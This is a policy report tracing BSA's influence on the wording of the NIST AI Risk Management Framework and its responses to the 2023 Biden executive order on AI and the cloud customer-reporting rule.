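# BSA, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the Biden executive order on AI

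## BSA and the origins of the NIST framework

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) is a trade association of companies that sell software to other businesses and to governments. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the part of the US Department of Commerce that publishes technical standards and guidance. In January 2023 NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence. BSA had commented on each draft, and it then urged the government to base federal AI policy on the final version. It did so in its response to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and in its advice on what became M-24-10, the White House budget office's rules for how federal agencies use AI.

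### The association and its members

According to TechTarget's reference article *BSA*, people long saw BSA as an anti-piracy enforcement body that sought settlements from users of unlicensed software. When its then president, Robert Holleyman (2005), testified to a Senate subcommittee, his subject was still piracy, with China and Russia as the hard cases. The group later restyled itself "BSA | The Software Alliance", the name on its AI papers from 2019 to 2023, and has since returned to the older form. BSA now describes itself as the trade association of the enterprise software industry, which makes programs for organisations rather than consumers.

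Kate Goodloe, a BSA managing director, testified before a House subcommittee in December 2023. *Testimony of Kate Goodloe* (Goodloe, 2023) lists 40 BSA members, including Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce, Oracle and Workday. Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI are not on the list.

BSA's papers repeatedly refer to developers and deployers of AI. A developer is an organisation that designs, codes or produces an AI system, and a deployer is one that uses a system, often after buying it from a developer. A company that builds a system for its own use is both.

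The two parties usually know different things. An employer that buys recruitment software decides which vacancies to use it for and how much weight to give its scores, while the seller chose the training data and has seen the test results. Aaron Cooper (2021), BSA's vice president for global policy, described two other cases to a House task force on AI. Some customers build a developer's text-analysis tool into their own products, and others retrain a model on data they do not let the developer see, for privacy or other reasons. If a law made the seller responsible for every use, BSA's members would face claims over choices they cannot observe, but making only the buyer responsible would probably not suit them either, because customers would hesitate to buy. BSA therefore has a commercial interest in how the law divides responsibility, and its often sensible arguments about who is best placed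 to manage a risk should be read with that in mind.

### The 2019 letter and the 2020 law

BSA asked for something like the AI RMF before Congress did. In May 2019, NIST was gathering comments for a plan on the government's role in setting AI standards. BSA responded with two requests in a five-page letter dated 31 May, *Developing a Federal Artificial Intelligence Standards Engagement Plan* (2019).

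BSA suggested that the United States take a bigger part in the international bodies then writing AI standards, chiefly the International Organization for Standardization and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. World Trade Organization rules generally require countries to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist, so a government that helps write those standards gives its exporters some protection against national rules that favour local firms. BSA also suggested formal working groups through which industry could advise the government's negotiators.

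BSA's other request was for NIST to bring companies and other interested parties together to write an "AI Lifecycle Risk Management Framework". BSA argued that problems can arise when a team designs an AI system, assembles its data, trains it or tests it, and again after release, whereas a single technical standard usually covers only one of those stages. The proposed framework would be voluntary and follow the phases of a system's life. It would also define terms such as fairness and robustness, so that everyone along the supply chain could discuss a risk in the same words. BSA wanted those definitions to be loose because the risk depends on how a system is used. It modeled the proposal on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a guide to managing the risk of attacks on computer systems.

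Nineteen months later Congress gave NIST much the same job. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence act. One section, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, gave NIST's director two years to work with public and private organisations on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The framework had to include common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness and case studies of its use, draw on industry best practice, and align with international standards where appropriate. Congress also barred NIST from requiring any specific technology product or service.

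The 2020 law's wording is close to that of BSA's letter in places. BSA had asked for "standards, guidelines, best practices, methodologies, procedures, and processes", and the law lists the same six items in the same order. The same list appears in the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014, where Congress used it for NIST's cybersecurity work. BSA and the drafters of the 2020 law most likely both copied that older text, so the match is not good evidence that BSA's lobbying shaped the law. BSA was also asking NIST to repeat something it had already done, and others could have had the same idea.

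### How NIST wrote it

NIST drafted the framework in public over eighteen months.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2021 | Request for information, with replies due by 15 September after an extension |
| 13 December 2021 | Concept paper, with comments due by 25 January 2022 |
| 17 March 2022 | First draft, followed by a workshop on 29–31 March |
| 18 August 2022 | Second draft, followed by a workshop on 18–19 October |
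| 26 January 2023 | Version 1.0 |

Most of these dates come from NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021). The deadlines come from NIST's news items on the request for information (2021) and the concept paper (2021). The day of the first draft comes from the law firm Wiley's note *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*, and the day of the second comes from the cover of that draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). Version 1.0 appeared about three weeks after the two years ended.

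### Functions, categories and subcategories

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

| Function | Work it covers | At the shop chain | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, training and lines of responsibility across the organisation | A named director must approve any hiring software before store managers use it | 6 | 19 |
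| Map | The purpose and setting of a particular system, and the people it could help or harm | The personnel office writes down which jobs the program will cover and which applicants it might wrongly turn away | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Testing and monitoring | Staff run last year's applications through the program and compare rejection rates for men and women | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Deciding what to do about the risks, and doing it | The program marks down people who took time off to raise children, so the chain reads applications by hand until the seller fixes it | 4 | 13 |

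The Govern function applies across the other three. NIST expects most organisations to set up their governance first, move on to Map, and revisit each function as the system and its surroundings change.

A category is a broad result that an organisation should reach, and its subcategories are the narrower results that make it up. Govern 6, for example, covers risks from other companies' software and data. Govern 6.1 is about having policies for those risks, including the risk of infringing intellectual property, and Govern 6.2 is about having a fallback when a high-risk outside system fails. For the shop chain, the seller of the ranking program is one of these outside companies.

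The AI RMF has 72 subcategories, and NIST states explicitly that they are not a checklist. An organisation may adopt all of them or only some, and it decides how much risk to accept within applicable laws and sector rules. Two companies can therefore both truthfully say they use the AI RMF while doing quite different things.

### What "voluntary" means

NIST is not a regulator, as it points out in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Cybersecurity Framework, and it cannot fine anyone for ignoring the AI RMF. Most organisations that use the older Cybersecurity Framework do so by choice. Other bodies can still make NIST's guidance mandatory, as they did with that framework.

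On 11 May 2017 President Trump signed *Executive Order 13800*, which told the head of every federal agency to start using the Cybersecurity Framework immediately and to report on the agency's risks within 90 days. "Departments and agencies will practice what we preach," said Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. The order also required agencies to use "any successor document" from NIST.

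That order bound agencies but not private companies, which face other pressures to follow NIST's guidance. NIST notes that some firms require their customers or suppliers to use the Cybersecurity Framework. In *Risky Business*, its note on the AI RMF, the law firm Morrison Foerster advised clients that NIST publications often become standard practice in an industry and that regulators may measure a company against them. As an example, it cited a 2016 blog post in which the Federal Trade Commission matched the functions of the Cybersecurity Framework to lapses it had alleged in its enforcement cases.

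This gives a trade association reason to argue over the wording of a voluntary document, because a president or a large customer can later make it compulsory as written. In 2023, BSA's Goodloe cited the 2017 mandate when arguing to Congress that the AI RMF should anchor federal AI policy. Some legislators have wanted to impose a similar mandate by statute. The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*, a House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would require federal agencies to use the AI RMF.

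### BSA's own framework

BSA published *Confronting Bias: BSA's Framework to Build Trust in AI* (the BSA Framework) in June 2021, the month before NIST's request for information, after a year's work with member companies. It is narrower than the AI RMF and covers only bias, which BSA defines as a system systematically and unjustifiably giving worse results to members of particular demographic groups. Its layout resembles that of NIST's frameworks, with functions at the top, categories below them, and more than 50 "diagnostic statements" at the bottom, each describing a single action.

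It centres on the impact assessment, a documented review of whom an AI system may affect, how, and what the organisation has done to reduce the harm. BSA did not want one for every system. A program that guesses which fonts a document uses may not need a full assessment, but one that influences who gets credit or housing does. For systems between these two, an organisation should consider how severe and likely the harm is, what kind of data the system was trained on, and how much a person oversees it. BSA rightly adds that human oversight alone does not make a system safe.

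The assessment covers the system at three stages. At the design stage, the team records what the system should predict and where its data came from. To show what can go wrong at this stage, BSA's guide describes a program that hospitals used to identify patients who needed urgent care. Its makers used past spending on a patient as a stand-in for medical need. Minority patients had historically had less access to care, so less had been spent on them, and the program ranked healthier white patients ahead of them.

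During development, the team chooses the variables, trains the model and tests it. Owning a Mac rather than a PC may help a lender predict whether someone repays a loan, but Mac ownership also correlates with race, so it can act as a proxy for race in a model that excludes it. BSA advises keeping such a variable only if it has a strong logical connection to what the model predicts, as income has to repayment. It says the team should then compare error rates across groups and have people who did not build the system review the results.

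Deployment brings the risk of drift, in which real-world conditions diverge from the model's training data. At this stage, the guide recommends monitoring, a plan for failures that names who will respond, and a way for people affected by consequential decisions to appeal them.

On governance, BSA recommends separate product, compliance and governance teams, a clear process for raising problems with executives, and senior leaders who are personally accountable for the decision to release a high-risk system. It also wants the teams to include people of varied backgrounds, and companies to consult outsiders where they lack that variety.

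BSA defends this flexible approach over fixed rules partly on mathematical grounds. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has counted at least 21 definitions of fairness, and no system can satisfy all of them at once, so someone has to choose. The point is sound, but BSA's approach lets the developer choose the definition for its own product. As a safeguard, BSA says the developer must write down its reasons. However, the reviewers it describes are mainly the company's own staff, and the company can decide what to tell the public.

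The BSA Framework divides responsibility for risk management according to three kinds of sale. If every customer gets the same finished model, the developer does most of the work. If customers can adapt or retrain the model with their own data, the two sides share the work. If the developer trains a model to order on the customer's data, they also share it, but the customer, as deployer, does most of it. The principle that responsibility follows control over the data and purpose is reasonable, and in the first case it puts a burden on BSA's members. The weakness is in how the work is shared. BSA says that many of these tasks can't be assigned in the abstract, so in practice seller and buyer must settle them by contract, and a small business buying from Microsoft or Oracle is unlikely to write the terms.

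BSA wanted legal requirements as well as voluntary guidance. In October 2021, a week before NIST's first workshop, Cooper addressed the House task force and asked Congress to require organisations to carry out impact assessments before deploying high-risk AI. He offered the BSA Framework as a roadmap for the legislation.

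## What BSA asked NIST to change, and what the final text says

BSA commented at every stage of NIST's drafting. It answered the request for information on 14 September 2021 (BSA, 2021), then commented on the concept paper in January 2022, the first draft in April and the second draft in September. Some of its requests would have made the guidance stricter, while others would have given companies more freedom over whom they consult. On the whole, NIST accepted the requests for freedom more fully.

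### Impact assessments and worked examples

The concept paper already contained the four functions, and BSA liked this structure. But BSA (2022) thought the discussion of risk was so abstract that readers might not see how to apply the framework to a real problem. It asked NIST to add hypothetical examples of organisations dealing with specific risks. These could be "profiles", NIST's term for the framework applied to a particular setting, such as hiring.

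BSA also wanted a category on impact assessments under Govern. Governance policies set out who must look at risks and when, but someone still has to examine what a given system might do to people. BSA asked for another category, under Map, on a system's technical make-up, especially its "target variable", the thing it predicts. For example, the hospital program in the BSA Framework predicted spending instead of medical need, and a description of the program's purpose would not have revealed the fault.

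The first draft organised much of its analysis around system characteristics, such as accuracy, privacy and explainability. In its letter to NIST of 29 April 2022, BSA warned that companies might examine these "in isolation from their impact on people". A lender, for example, could have an accurate and secure model without having asked who would be refused credit. BSA suggested a sample analysis of a hypothetical system to show how to connect a characteristic to a possible harm. In September it again asked for more on impact assessments, and pointed out that NIST could reuse language from its own publication on bias in AI.

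### Which systems to assess first

Office software now contains many small AI features, such as spam filters and font recognition, and BSA argued that no organisation could apply the whole framework to all of them. In January it had asked for criteria for judging the overall risk of a particular use, though it did not want NIST to label whole industries high-risk. BSA's April letter suggested three questions for finding the "consequential" systems that should come first:

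- Is the system vital to the organisation's ability to operate?
- Does its use have legal effects on people, or determine who is eligible for important opportunities in life?
- Could it cause significant physical or psychological injury, or otherwise threaten someone's human rights?

A hiring program meets the second test. A program that predicts faults in a phone company's network might meet only the first, because its failure would hurt the company first. Each company would answer the questions about itself, which takes little technical knowledge and so suits the small organisations BSA had in mind. BSA did not say whether a single "yes" should be enough.

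### Who knows what about a retrained hiring tool

In both April and September, BSA complained that NIST seemed to assume that an organisation using the framework had "full visibility into and control over the entire lifecycle" of its AI system. But the shop chain might buy its ranking program from a software company and retrain it on records of its own past hires.

| Subject | What the seller knows | What the shop chain knows |
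|---|---|---|
| Data behind the original model | Where it came from and whom it left out | Only what the seller discloses |
| Data used for retraining | Perhaps nothing, if the chain keeps it private | What is in its personnel records |
| Test results | How the version it sold performed | How the retrained version performs, if the chain tests it |
| Use | What it advertised the program for | Which jobs the program covers and how much its scores count |

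Under Map 2.3 of the second draft, NIST expected an organisation to document how it had collected and selected data and whether the data were representative. The chain could not do this for the original model. Map 1.1 called for a description of the intended setting and users, which the seller could give only in general terms. If the retrained program began to reject more women, the cause might be the original data, the chain's past hiring or a cut-off score that managers had chosen, and neither company could check all three alone.

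BSA asked NIST to explain that developers and deployers often share the work of managing risk, and that the right split depends on the model and on how far the deployer customises or retrains it. In September it also asked NIST to address customers who use a system outside its intended purpose. It did not want "bright lines" about who does what. The complaint was fair, but guidance of this kind, like the BSA Framework, would still leave the developer and deployer to settle the details by contract.

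### Where BSA wanted stricter guidance

BSA's April letter came with a chart comparing the BSA Framework with NIST's first draft, practice by practice. Green meant NIST had a comparable practice, yellow meant NIST's draft needed more detail, and red meant the practice was missing. BSA reported a high degree of overlap. Because the list of practices came from the BSA Framework, the chart could show gaps in NIST's draft but not in the BSA Framework.

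Several recommendations in the chart would have given companies, including BSA's members, more to do. Under NIST's first draft, executives would regard decisions about AI as ultimately their responsibility. BSA wanted them to approve governance policies and make the "go/no-go" decision on high-risk systems. The draft mentioned independent review only under the Map function, and BSA wanted it under Govern as well so that it would apply throughout a system's development.

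BSA also wanted organisations to record where their training data came from, how they chose the model's input variables and why they chose that type of model. The BSA Framework itself calls for records good enough to recreate the training data. BSA's other recommendations included clear routes for staff to raise problems, monitoring for drift, and unscheduled tests when a system needs them. BSA wanted companies that left a risk in place to record why they had judged it acceptable.

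These requests make it hard to describe BSA's campaign as one for lighter guidance. But the requested changes may have been less of a burden for BSA's members than for other companies, because members had helped write the BSA Framework and some probably followed much of it already.

### In-house auditors and outside voices

BSA also sought more room for companies. In April it asked NIST to clarify that "auditors" could be employees of the developer or deployer, because it feared readers would take the word to mean only outside firms. It urged NIST to avoid terms that might look like a policy preference.

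In its September submission, *Comments on NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), BSA similarly asked that the term "external stakeholders" include in-house staff from outside the team that had built or deployed the system. It said the need to consult people outside the company should depend on the system's risk and the internal team's diversity and expertise. It also proposed text making deployers responsible for decisions about how AI systems are used.

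One objection is that these changes favour software vendors and weaken outside scrutiny. If a colleague from another department counts as external, a company can follow the guidance on external feedback without talking to any job applicants, and that colleague has the same employer to please. The sentence about deployers also favours sellers, because a company that advertises a program for screening applicants has already chosen much of the context in which customers will use it.

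The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, wanted NIST to move in the opposite direction. The ACLU's *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), dated a day after BSA's submission, argued that communities affected by AI should be "key decision-makers" with more than a "consultative" role. It also called for ways to contest a decision and opt out of an automated evaluation without penalty.

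BSA's position has some merit. Few people would want a public consultation on a spam filter, and an employee can often see test results that a company would not show to outsiders. BSA's reason for its position on deployers was that vendors of general-purpose systems may know little about how customers use them. The BSA Framework also gives duties to sellers. According to BSA's chart, they should document a system's limits and intended uses well enough for the buyer to assess the risks, and check their marketing against what the system can do.

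The objection seems stronger on consultation than on deployers. An internal reviewer can find out whether a hiring program works as designed, but is less likely to know how it treats an applicant with an unusual career. Companies need both internal and outside review for high-risk systems, and BSA's broad definition of "external" would let them substitute internal review for outside review.

### The second draft and version 1.0 side by side

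NIST published version 1.0 four months after BSA's last submission. The table compares the passages for which BSA proposed wording or a specific change.

| Passage and result | Second draft | BSA's request | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 5.1: adopted | Organisations gather "external stakeholder feedback" | Feedback from stakeholders "external to the team that developed or deployed the AI system" | Feedback from "those external to the team that developed or deployed the AI system" |
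| Introduction to Map: adopted, then loosened further | The function "necessitates" engagement with external stakeholders | Same definition of "external"; the need varies with the system's risk and the internal team's make-up | Engagement "enhanced" the function's implementation and may also vary with organisational policies |
| Measure 1.3: adopted, with a different test | External stakeholders and affected communities "are consulted" | The need for consultation varies with the system's risk | Consultation happens "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance" |
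| Descriptions of design and development: partly adopted | No statement about who decides on use | Add to both that deployers are responsible for "contextual decisions" about use | The statement appears under deployment instead |
| Third-party risk: adopted | Other companies' systems can complicate risk measurement | Risk comes from the software itself and from users who customise it | Risk comes from the product itself "and how it is used" |

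In Govern 5.1, NIST changed BSA's "stakeholders" to "those" and adopted the rest of the proposal. It used the same eleven-word definition of outsiders in Map 5.1 and Measure 1.3, where BSA had not proposed wording. NIST needed a substitute for "stakeholder" because it was removing the word from most of the document. The substitute also changed who counts, because it covers colleagues as well as people outside the company. A company that wants to ask only colleagues can cite the new wording.

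NIST weakened Measure 1.3 more than BSA had asked. BSA wanted consultation to depend on the risk of the system, so a hiring program would need more than a font detector, regardless of who used them. NIST tied consultation to the organisation's risk tolerance, which it defines as the organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. A company that is comfortable with risk can therefore consult fewer people about the same hiring program. NIST also weakened the verb "necessitates" in the introduction to Map, which BSA had kept.

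BSA got less than it wanted on deployers. Its proposed sentences described what designers and developers do and then continued "but deployers are responsible", which would have worked as a disclaimer for sellers. NIST split the sentences, using the first halves for designers and developers and the second halves for deployers. It also added that designers are responsible for making the system "lawful and fit-for-purpose".

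Version 1.0 gave companies more discretion over whom to consult during an assessment, but it also added some outside scrutiny once a system was in use. A new subcategory, Measure 3.3, covers ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. Another, Manage 4.3, has organisations tell affected communities about incidents and errors.

NIST's response to BSA's broader requests was more mixed.

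| Request | What version 1.0 contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that one organisation may not see a system's whole life | An acknowledgement that those in charge of one part often lack "full visibility or control" over others | Adopted |
| Frame Map's analysis around "impacts", good and bad, in place of "risk and harms" | Map 5, on impacts, which NIST had already reworded in the second draft | Adopted |
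| Explain how customisation affects the division of responsibility | A statement that all parties share responsibility; customisation appears only as a factor in setting priorities | Partly adopted |
| Cover a system's technical make-up under Map | Map 2.1, on a system's tasks and methods, but nothing on the target variable | Partly adopted |
| Help organisations choose which systems to assess first | Higher priority for systems that use sensitive data or affect people, but not BSA's three questions | Partly adopted |
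| Have executives take go/no-go decisions on high-risk systems | Executives take responsibility for risk decisions, and someone unspecified decides whether a system proceeds | Partly adopted |
| Put independent review under Govern | Independent review under Measure, where in-house experts may do it | Partly adopted |
| Require detailed records of data and modelling choices | Documentation of data selection, and a remark that records of data's origins can help transparency | Partly adopted |
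| Record why the organisation accepted a remaining risk | Manage 1.4, which covers the remaining risk but not the reason | Partly adopted |
| Add a Govern category on impact assessments | A general reference to processes for assessing impacts | Not adopted |
| Include worked examples | None, though NIST names hiring and fair housing as possible profiles | Not adopted |
| State that auditors may be in-house | Auditors appear in a list, without the clarification | Not adopted |

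Impact assessments are the most striking case, because BSA raised them in January, April and September. NIST kept a sentence about their usefulness and listed the tasks of the people who carry them out, but it gave no method. It also changed the Manage 1 category, which dealt with risks based on "impact assessments" in the second draft but only "assessments" in version 1.0. The final text also lacks worked examples, which is surprising because Congress called for case studies in the 2020 law.

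### How much of this was BSA's doing

BSA was one of many commenters. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists more than 70 submissions, including separate ones from BSA members Microsoft, Intel and Workday. Microsoft, Workday and IBM had filed their own comments on the first draft, according to NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022).

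Some other commenters wanted the same things as BSA. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another trade association, told NIST that developers of general-purpose systems have less control over the systems' effects than deployers do. Like BSA, it asked for criteria for judging the risk of a particular use without labelling whole sectors high-risk. It also wanted NIST to separate systems that affect people from those that, for example, analyse weather data. NIST's new passage on priorities makes much the same distinction, so it looks closer to ITI's request than to BSA's three questions.

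NIST borrowed from very different commenters. ITI wanted a statement that being unable to measure a risk does not imply "high or infinite risk". In version 1.0, NIST wrote that it does not imply "either a high or low risk", which is fairer. The ACLU had asked for guidance on alternatives to AI, and NIST inserted "non-AI" before "alternative systems" in Manage 2.1. NIST did not adopt the ACLU's larger demand to make affected communities decision-makers.

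There is good evidence that BSA influenced the passages on outsiders and deployers. It is stronger than the evidence from the matching list in BSA's 2019 letter and the 2020 law, which had an obvious older source. The eleven-word definition of outsiders is absent from NIST's second draft and appears first in BSA's comments and then in version 1.0. The same is true of the statements that developers "provide the initial infrastructure of AI systems" and that deployers make the "contextual decisions". Another commenter could have proposed one of these phrases, but BSA was probably the source of at least one.

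When version 1.0 appeared, however, Cooper said in BSA's *NIST Risk Management Framework Promotes Responsible AI Development* (2023) that the AI RMF "constructively builds upon" the BSA Framework. He pointed to shared features, such as attention to a system's whole life cycle and recognition of impact assessments.

NIST had the chance to use the BSA Framework. BSA had sent it the comparison chart and had launched the BSA Framework at an event with Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department includes NIST. But the features the two documents share are weak evidence that NIST did use it, because both resemble NIST's earlier frameworks. In version 1.0, NIST credits its diagram of an AI system's life cycle to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, and does not mention BSA's work. NIST followed BSA least on impact assessments, which are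 central to the BSA Framework. BSA's comments very probably changed the text, but there is much less evidence for its claim about the BSA Framework's influence.

### The revision now under way

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. NIST has posted a notice that it is revising the framework. Neither "misinformation" nor "climate change" appears in version 1.0, so the instruction mainly affects related passages on diverse teams and Govern 3, which covers diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce.

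That could alter the effect of a change that BSA proposed in September 2022 and NIST made in version 1.0. BSA had argued that a company might need to consult outsiders less if its own team was diverse and expert, and NIST accepted the make-up of the internal team as a reason to vary consultation. If NIST deletes the guidance on diverse teams but keeps that change, companies will still have a reason to consult fewer outsiders, but the guidance that helped to justify it will be gone.

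## BSA's response to the October 2023 executive order

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, nine months after NIST released version 1.0 of the AI RMF. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the framework several official uses. The order covered subjects from visas to weapons, and BSA later filed detailed comments on how to carry out some of it.

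### What the order required

The order told NIST to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. It also gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to incorporate the AI RMF, "as appropriate", into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory. Power companies that had not used the AI RMF might therefore have been required to follow parts of it.

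The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on military supplies, to demand reports from two groups. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models" had to describe their training plans, their security measures and the results of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. The order set thresholds that would apply until the Department of Commerce chose its own:

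| What triggers a report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| A computing cluster | Machines in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second |

A cluster that only just qualified, running at full theoretical speed, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the general model threshold.

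The Commerce Department also had to propose rules requiring American cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of their services would have to check their customers' identities.

Commerce also had to report on ways to trace where digital content came from and to label or detect content made by AI. On civil rights, the order relied mostly on existing law. It directed the attorney general to coordinate enforcement against discrimination involving AI, and the Department of Labor to publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring.

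### BSA's first reactions

BSA (2023) welcomed the order on the day Biden signed it. It praised the use of the AI RMF in government purchasing, the work on content authentication and the measures to attract skilled workers. It was also pleased that the order adopted its recommendation to identify how civil rights laws could prevent discrimination by AI. BSA added that "enforcing existing laws is important – but it is not enough" and asked Congress for legislation. It did not mention the reports on large models or the cloud checks. BSA described the order as "forthcoming", so it may not yet have seen the full text.

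Kate Goodloe testified for BSA to the House subcommittee on 6 December, five weeks after the executive order was issued. She listed eight "positive steps" in the order, starting with the promotion of the AI RMF and including content authentication and coordinated civil rights enforcement. She grouped the reporting and cloud duties separately and neither endorsed nor objected to them. She called them "notable and important obligations" and said their effects would depend on how the government carried them out.

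BSA had little reason to oppose the reporting duty at that point. Goodloe said that, as BSA understood it, no existing model met the threshold. The cloud duty was a more immediate concern because BSA's members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, which all sell cloud computing.

### The cloud rule

The Commerce Department proposed its cloud rule in January 2024. Providers would have to run a formal programme for identifying foreign customers and report those training certain large models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). The proposal also carried out an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 against hackers who rent American servers.

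On 25 April, BSA (2024) responded with a ten-page filing. BSA supported customer checks in principle but asked Commerce to handle the two orders separately, since one was about criminals misusing the cloud and the other was mostly about legitimate customers training AI. It also asked for an explicit exemption for companies that sell finished software over the internet, as many of its members do.

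BSA objected that Commerce had defined a large model too vaguely for the AI reports. It proposed a threshold based on computing power, such as the order's 10²⁶ operations. BSA conceded that this threshold would miss powerful smaller models and catch some harmless uses, but a provider can measure computing power more easily than it can guess whether a customer's model might spread misinformation.

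BSA also raised a legal problem under the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars providers from giving the government customer records without legal process. The Act requires a subpoena for names, addresses and payment details, a court order for other records, and a warrant for the content of communications. BSA argued that the proposed reports would contain all or most of this information and that Commerce had not provided for any such process.

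BSA proposed that foreign customers report themselves and that providers check only that they had done so. This would spare providers from inspecting data that their contracts often forbid them to see. However, the proposal was weaker than BSA's legal objection, because a customer who meant to build a tool for cyberattacks would have reason to lie, and the provider would not check whether the report was true.

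BSA also asked Commerce to cut the time for keeping customer records from two years to 90 days, and to drop criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison. BSA thought the proposed civil fines of $250,000 or twice the transaction's value were sufficient.

### Why BSA wanted a law as well

BSA had asked Congress for a law on impact assessments in 2021, and in 2023 it renewed and widened the request. Victoria Espinel (2023), BSA's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee on 12 September, in *Testimony of Victoria Espinel*, that documents like the BSA Framework "are not enough, and legislation is needed". She proposed that Congress require companies with high-risk AI to do three things:

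- set up a risk management programme, with policies, responsible staff and a process for assessing systems;
- carry out an impact assessment of each high-risk use every year;
- certify publicly that they have met these requirements.

The law would require a company to manage its risks, and the company could use the AI RMF to set up a programme for doing so. Espinel argued that a fixed list of technical requirements would soon become outdated, whereas a programme could change with the technology.

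She also said that businesses and consumers would buy AI only if they trusted it, and that the United States would have more influence over foreign rules if it had its own. Goodloe added in December that a law would last longer and be more consistent than an executive order. The order was revoked less than fourteen months later. A legal duty would also benefit BSA's members by imposing similar work on their competitors.

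In a second *Testimony of Victoria Espinel* (2023), given to a House subcommittee on 18 October, Espinel proposed that developers carry out "design evaluations" and deployers conduct impact assessments, each tailored to what that party could know and do.

### Can companies assess themselves?

An obvious objection is that companies would be judging their own products. Two groups raised a similar concern about a different rule, which Commerce proposed in September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would make the order's reports on large models and clusters a regular requirement. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes quarterly reports that would cover a company's plans for the next six months.

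The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, asked in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* for outside evaluators and civil society to have a larger role in that process, and for a way for individual employees to report voluntarily. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, Chaudhry (2024) made a similar case in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, asking for fuller reports that would give a more valid picture of red-teaming results and for a confidential channel for workers. Neither group was discussing BSA's proposed law, but their reasoning applies to it, because a regulator that hears only from management may not learn what management wants to hide.

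BSA answered that regulators could check companies' assessments. Espinel wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to be able to review them during an investigation. BSA later told NIST that assessments are valuable mainly because they make a company examine and change its own practices, and that outsiders would trust the process more if they knew regulators could ask to see the results.

That is a real safeguard, but it works only once the FTC has a reason to investigate. A woman rejected by the shop chain's program could read the chain's certificate, but Espinel's proposal would not give her the figures comparing rejection rates for men and women, so she might never suspect a problem or complain. A channel for employees would help, because they may have seen the figures.

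BSA's filing on the cloud rule also weakens its case for certificates. In that filing, BSA opposed making providers certify their customer checks every year, partly because the certificates "will not prevent the activity the Department seeks to curb", so it evidently understood that a certificate alone does little. The comparison is imperfect because BSA's proposed law would require assessments as well as certificates.

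### Did the order go too far?

Other critics objected to the order itself. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, testified to Goodloe's subcommittee in March 2024. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) counted 136 tasks for officials. He accepted that a president could direct the government's own use of AI, but not that Biden could impose new duties on private companies without Congress.

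He argued that the Defense Production Act exists to increase production in emergencies. He said AI was already advancing quickly, there was no emergency, and Biden was using the act to collect documents indefinitely. Chilson thought the most likely legal basis was section 705, which the government normally uses to survey whether industry can supply its defence needs. Commerce did later propose amending its rules on such surveys, but open-ended reporting on commercial products still seems to stretch that power.

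Chilson also objected that the order's definition of AI was broad enough to cover financial software from the 1980s. Like Morrison Foerster, he warned that regulators could hold companies to voluntary guidance, and he thought courts might too.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI EO Timeline* (2023) was milder. The Chamber called the order a step towards a good framework but feared that short, overlapping deadlines would leave too little time for consultation. It also told agencies to stay within the powers Congress had given them.

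BSA agreed with part of Chilson's criticism. Goodloe likewise asked officials to consult industry closely and wanted Congress to take the lead, though she did not challenge Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. To address the concern about breadth, BSA proposed reserving the heaviest duties for high-risk uses, so that they would not apply to old accounting software. BSA disagreed most with Chilson about guidance becoming binding, since it wanted Congress to require the kind of programme that the AI RMF describes. Chilson also warned that a company that falsely claims to follow a standard may face an FTC deception case. This supports BSA's case for public certificates, because a false certificate would be such a claim.

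### Advice to NIST on carrying out the order

NIST asked for advice on its tasks under the order, and BSA (2024) replied on 1 February. Much of the reply repeated BSA's earlier positions on impact assessments and the different roles of developers and deployers.

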